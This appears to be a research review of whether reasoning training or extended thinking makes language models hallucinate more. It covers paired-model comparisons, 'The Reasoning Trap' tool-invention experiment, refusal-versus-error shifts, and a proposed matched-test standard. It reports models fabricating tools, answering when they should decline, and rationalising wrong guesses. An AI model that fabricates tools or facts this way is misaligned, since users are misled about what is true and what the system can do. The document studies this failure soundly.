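A different test can reverse the ranking of models. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked models questions about images and found that GPT-5.2 hallucinated more than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. They argue that stronger reasoning doesn't bring better factual grounding. They also cite Qwen3-VL-8B, which reasons better than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B but hallucinated on more items (32.7% compared with 29.8%). Most of that difference came from failures such as answering when the model should have refused. On knowledge questions, the two models had nearly equal rates, 27.3% and 27.2%.

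The models in each of these comparisons also differ in training data and methods, and sometimes in size or answer length. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini's longer answers scored badly on their coarsest measure, but when they scored individual claims, Gemini was not much more prone to fabrication than GPT.

### Comparing a model before and after training

To measure the effect of reasoning training, researchers need the same model with and without it. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, approximated this with 12 pairs, each consisting of a reasoning model and a related version that doesn't reason. They asked factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA without supplying any documents. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, depended on the training recipe:

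| Reasoning training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Demonstrations only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full recipe generally reduces hallucination, while either half alone increases it. The pairs are too loosely matched to establish this. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a finished chat model, because the base model was too expensive to run. They compared Qwen3-32B with the same model with reasoning switched off, which tests the effect of thinking, not of training. Of the four successful pairs, only the one from the GLM family used a base model for comparison. That pair's gain on SimpleQA was 0.6 points, or about 26 of 4,326 questions. The recipes also came from different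 developers, who used different data and rewards.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of hallucination too, because it also falls when a model declines to answer or never reaches an answer. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only by reinforcement learning tended to get stuck repeating themselves or give answers that didn't match their reasoning. The accuracy of one such model, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Missing or unusable answers may account for some of that drop, so finding out how much of it was hallucination would require counting the false answers.

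Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, found much more hallucination on three other benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning traces. They suspect that rewarding only the final answer leaves bad steps uncorrected. One of their rates counts a model's false judgements, whereas Yao and colleagues counted right answers, so the two papers' results could conflict even for the same model. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes the effect of the full training recipe as debated.

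The effect may depend on what the training rewards. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that by default reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions improved their recall. If reasoning training does increase hallucination, the cause may be training on mathematics and code with too little training on recall.

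The best-controlled evidence that more reasoning brings more hallucination concerns tools, such as a program that looks up the weather. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from 296 tools. In one version, the user requests a tool but the system provides none. In the other, the system provides only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model counts as hallucinating if it invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

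Yin and colleagues first trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems, using reinforcement learning. Its hallucination rates rose along with its maths score, although the training involved no tools. They then trained the same starting model on tool tasks in two ways. The data, reward and settings were the same, but only one version had to write out its reasoning before acting:

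| | Hallucinates with no tool | Hallucinates with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

With no tool available, training without reasoning raised the hallucination rate by 6.6 points, and the reasoning step added another 48.8. The choice of questions can't explain the second increase, since its 95% confidence interval across 296 questions is about 42 to 55 points. General damage to the model is also unlikely to explain it, because the model's score on an instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

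The model that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better, which may explain some of its extra hallucination. A model that has learned more about calling tools may call them more readily when it shouldn't. If hallucination rose in proportion to the task score, the model without reasoning would reach a hallucination rate of about 60% by the time it scored 0.45. On that rough assumption, better learning would explain more than a third of the gap in hallucination between the two models.

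The prompt may also matter. In the irrelevant-tool test, the prompt instructed reasoning models to think and then "conduct function calling", which encourages a call even when no suitable tool exists. A fair comparison would give the other models the same encouragement. That instruction can't explain the result with no tool, where the prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant."

Yin and colleagues then trained the reasoning model to admit when a tool was missing. Its hallucination rate with no tool available fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its score on tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. This shows that the behaviour was hard to remove without hurting performance on tool tasks, but one attempt with one training method can't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, as they claim. Adding an instruction not to use missing tools lowered the rate by less than three percentage points.

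### Thinking longer about the same question

Switching reasoning on and off in one model removes differences in training. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, did this with three models on short factual questions, most of which need no chain of deductions. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers would be right. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability *p*, this is:

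pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and sometimes nearly doubled it. Pass@k measures whether at least one of k attempts is right, so a model can score well even if a user who asks once is unlikely to see the right answer. An answer with a 2% chance on each attempt has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

The gain in ordinary accuracy was smaller. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% without reasoning and 27.9% with it. Much of that gain didn't depend on the trace's content, since accuracy was still 26.2% when the researchers replaced the trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. More filler helped only up to a point, and on this set performance declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

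Relevant facts helped too. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning and the right one after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers supplied the facts from its trace, without the answer itself. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

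Better recall doesn't guarantee fewer false answers, because a model can turn some of its refusals into right answers and others into wrong ones. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the thinking time of 14 models and counted right, wrong and declined answers. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. For most models, more thinking brought no consistent gain in accuracy, and it often brought more wrong answers. The changes on SimpleQA, as shares of all questions, included:

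| Model | Change in wrong answers with more thinking |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

Most of these changes came from how often the models chose to answer rather than decline. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned for less time. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the errors that disappeared became refusals, not correct answers. Longer reasoning can therefore make a model answer more often or less often, and a test that forced every model to answer would miss most of the effect.

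Zhao and colleagues also suspect confirmation bias, in which a model invents support for an early guess. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b moves from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which is wrong. They add that its wrong answers first appear 17% of the way through the trace at high effort and 46% at low effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer actually came later, about three times as many tokens into the trace. The model may still have defended its guess afterwards, but testing this would require planting a guess and varying how long the model thinks after it.

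These results are compatible with the gains in recall because Gekhman and colleagues compared no reasoning with some reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared some reasoning with more. Zhao and colleagues note that switching thinking on can help even if extending it doesn't. They also argue that extra computation can't supply arbitrary facts the model doesn't contain, such as an obscure birthday.

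Thinking also had a smaller effect on tool use than training did. When Yin and colleagues switched on thinking in Qwen3-8B, its hallucination rate with no tool rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four questions. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. For Qwen3-32B, both rates rose by about four points.

### The matched test

Yu and colleagues propose a test for the suspected trade-off, in which a single change makes a model better at reasoning but less reliable about facts. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, with higher scores better for both. The trade-off occurs if:

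ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

The margins δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and loss that matter, and researchers must choose them before the test. A study of thinking time must use one trained model and keep its other settings fixed. A study of training must start both versions from the same base and control everything except the feature being tested. Both versions must answer the same questions, and the same evaluator must judge their answers. The uncertainty must also be small enough to show that both changes exceed their margins.

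Here are four invented results, with margins of three points for reasoning and two for factual reliability. The ranges are confidence intervals that allow for testing two outcomes at once:

| Change in reasoning | Change in factual reliability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| +5 to +11 | −9 to −3 | the trade-off occurs |
| +5 to +11 | −6 to 0 | undecided |
| −3 to +3 | −9 to −3 | factual harm, but no clear gain in reasoning |
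| +5 to +11 | −1 to +3 | no factual loss as large as the margin |

Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this standard, 34 from their survey's collection and 24 from further searches. None met it, even without the requirements for margins and reported uncertainty, so the main obstacle was the studies' design. Yao and colleagues' pairs differ in data, reward and training method. Zhao and colleagues controlled thinking time but had no separate measure of reasoning ability. Gekhman and colleagues found that traces with a false fact led to fewer right answers, but they observed those errors rather than planting them. Another study switched thinking on in Qwen3 and found a net gain, with some right answers turning wrong, but the prompts and sampling settings also changed.

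The audit leaves the question open because a study that did not measure both changes can't show whether the trade-off exists. Evidence against it would need to show a clear gain in reasoning and an interval that rules out a meaningful factual loss, as in the last row of the table. The 58 failures to meet the standard do not count as evidence of this kind.

### Whether the standard is too strict

This standard is stricter than some purposes require. Testing whether longer thinking causes more hallucination doesn't require showing that reasoning also improved. The extra wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b are evidence that it does under Zhao and colleagues' prompt, even if the model reasoned no better. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to adopt a complete training recipe doesn't need to isolate the effect of one component, only to compare the same base model with and without the recipe. The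 strict standard is appropriate for the stronger claim that improving a model's reasoning makes it less factually reliable.

The standard is also too loose in one respect, because it doesn't specify how to measure factual reliability. From o1 to o3, the share of right answers on PersonQA rose by 12 percentage points and the share of wrong answers rose by 17. If those two models were a matched pair, factual reliability would have improved by the first measure and worsened by the second. Researchers should therefore choose both the measure and the margins in advance.

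*The Reasoning Trap* comes closest to meeting the standard. It compares two training methods that differ in one specified feature, and the version with reasoning scored higher on tool tasks but hallucinated far more. Whether it qualifies depends partly on what counts as factual reliability. A model that invents a tool and its output makes a false claim about the system it is working in, which is a hallucination when checked against the list of available tools. The same model might still answer factual questions well. Yu and colleagues treat calls to invented tools as failures of action, and they do not include *The Reasoning Trap* among the eight candidate comparisons they discuss in detail.

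Even on the broader reading, the evidence falls short of the full standard. Yin and colleagues set no margins and report one result for each method, without measuring how much results vary between training runs. Training also rewarded the score on tool tasks, so that score may partly reflect practice with the format. An independent test of tool use does show a gain, from 13.6% to 23.5%, but it compares the reasoning version with the untrained model, not with the version trained without reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that adding a reasoning step to this training recipe made one small model much more likely to invent tools, but it doesn't establish that reasoning generally increases hallucination.

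The audit covers work available by 30 August 2026. The September result for GPT-6 Astra doesn't meet the standard either, because it compares two complete systems and the hallucination rate fell.

A more decisive experiment would extend Yin and colleagues' design. Researchers would train several copies of one base model with a reasoning step and several without, then test every copy with and without thinking. Comparing the two groups under the same test conditions would measure the effect of training, and comparing each copy's results with and without thinking would measure the effect of thinking. Every copy would need to take a reasoning test unrelated to its training and answer the same factual questions, with the option to decline.
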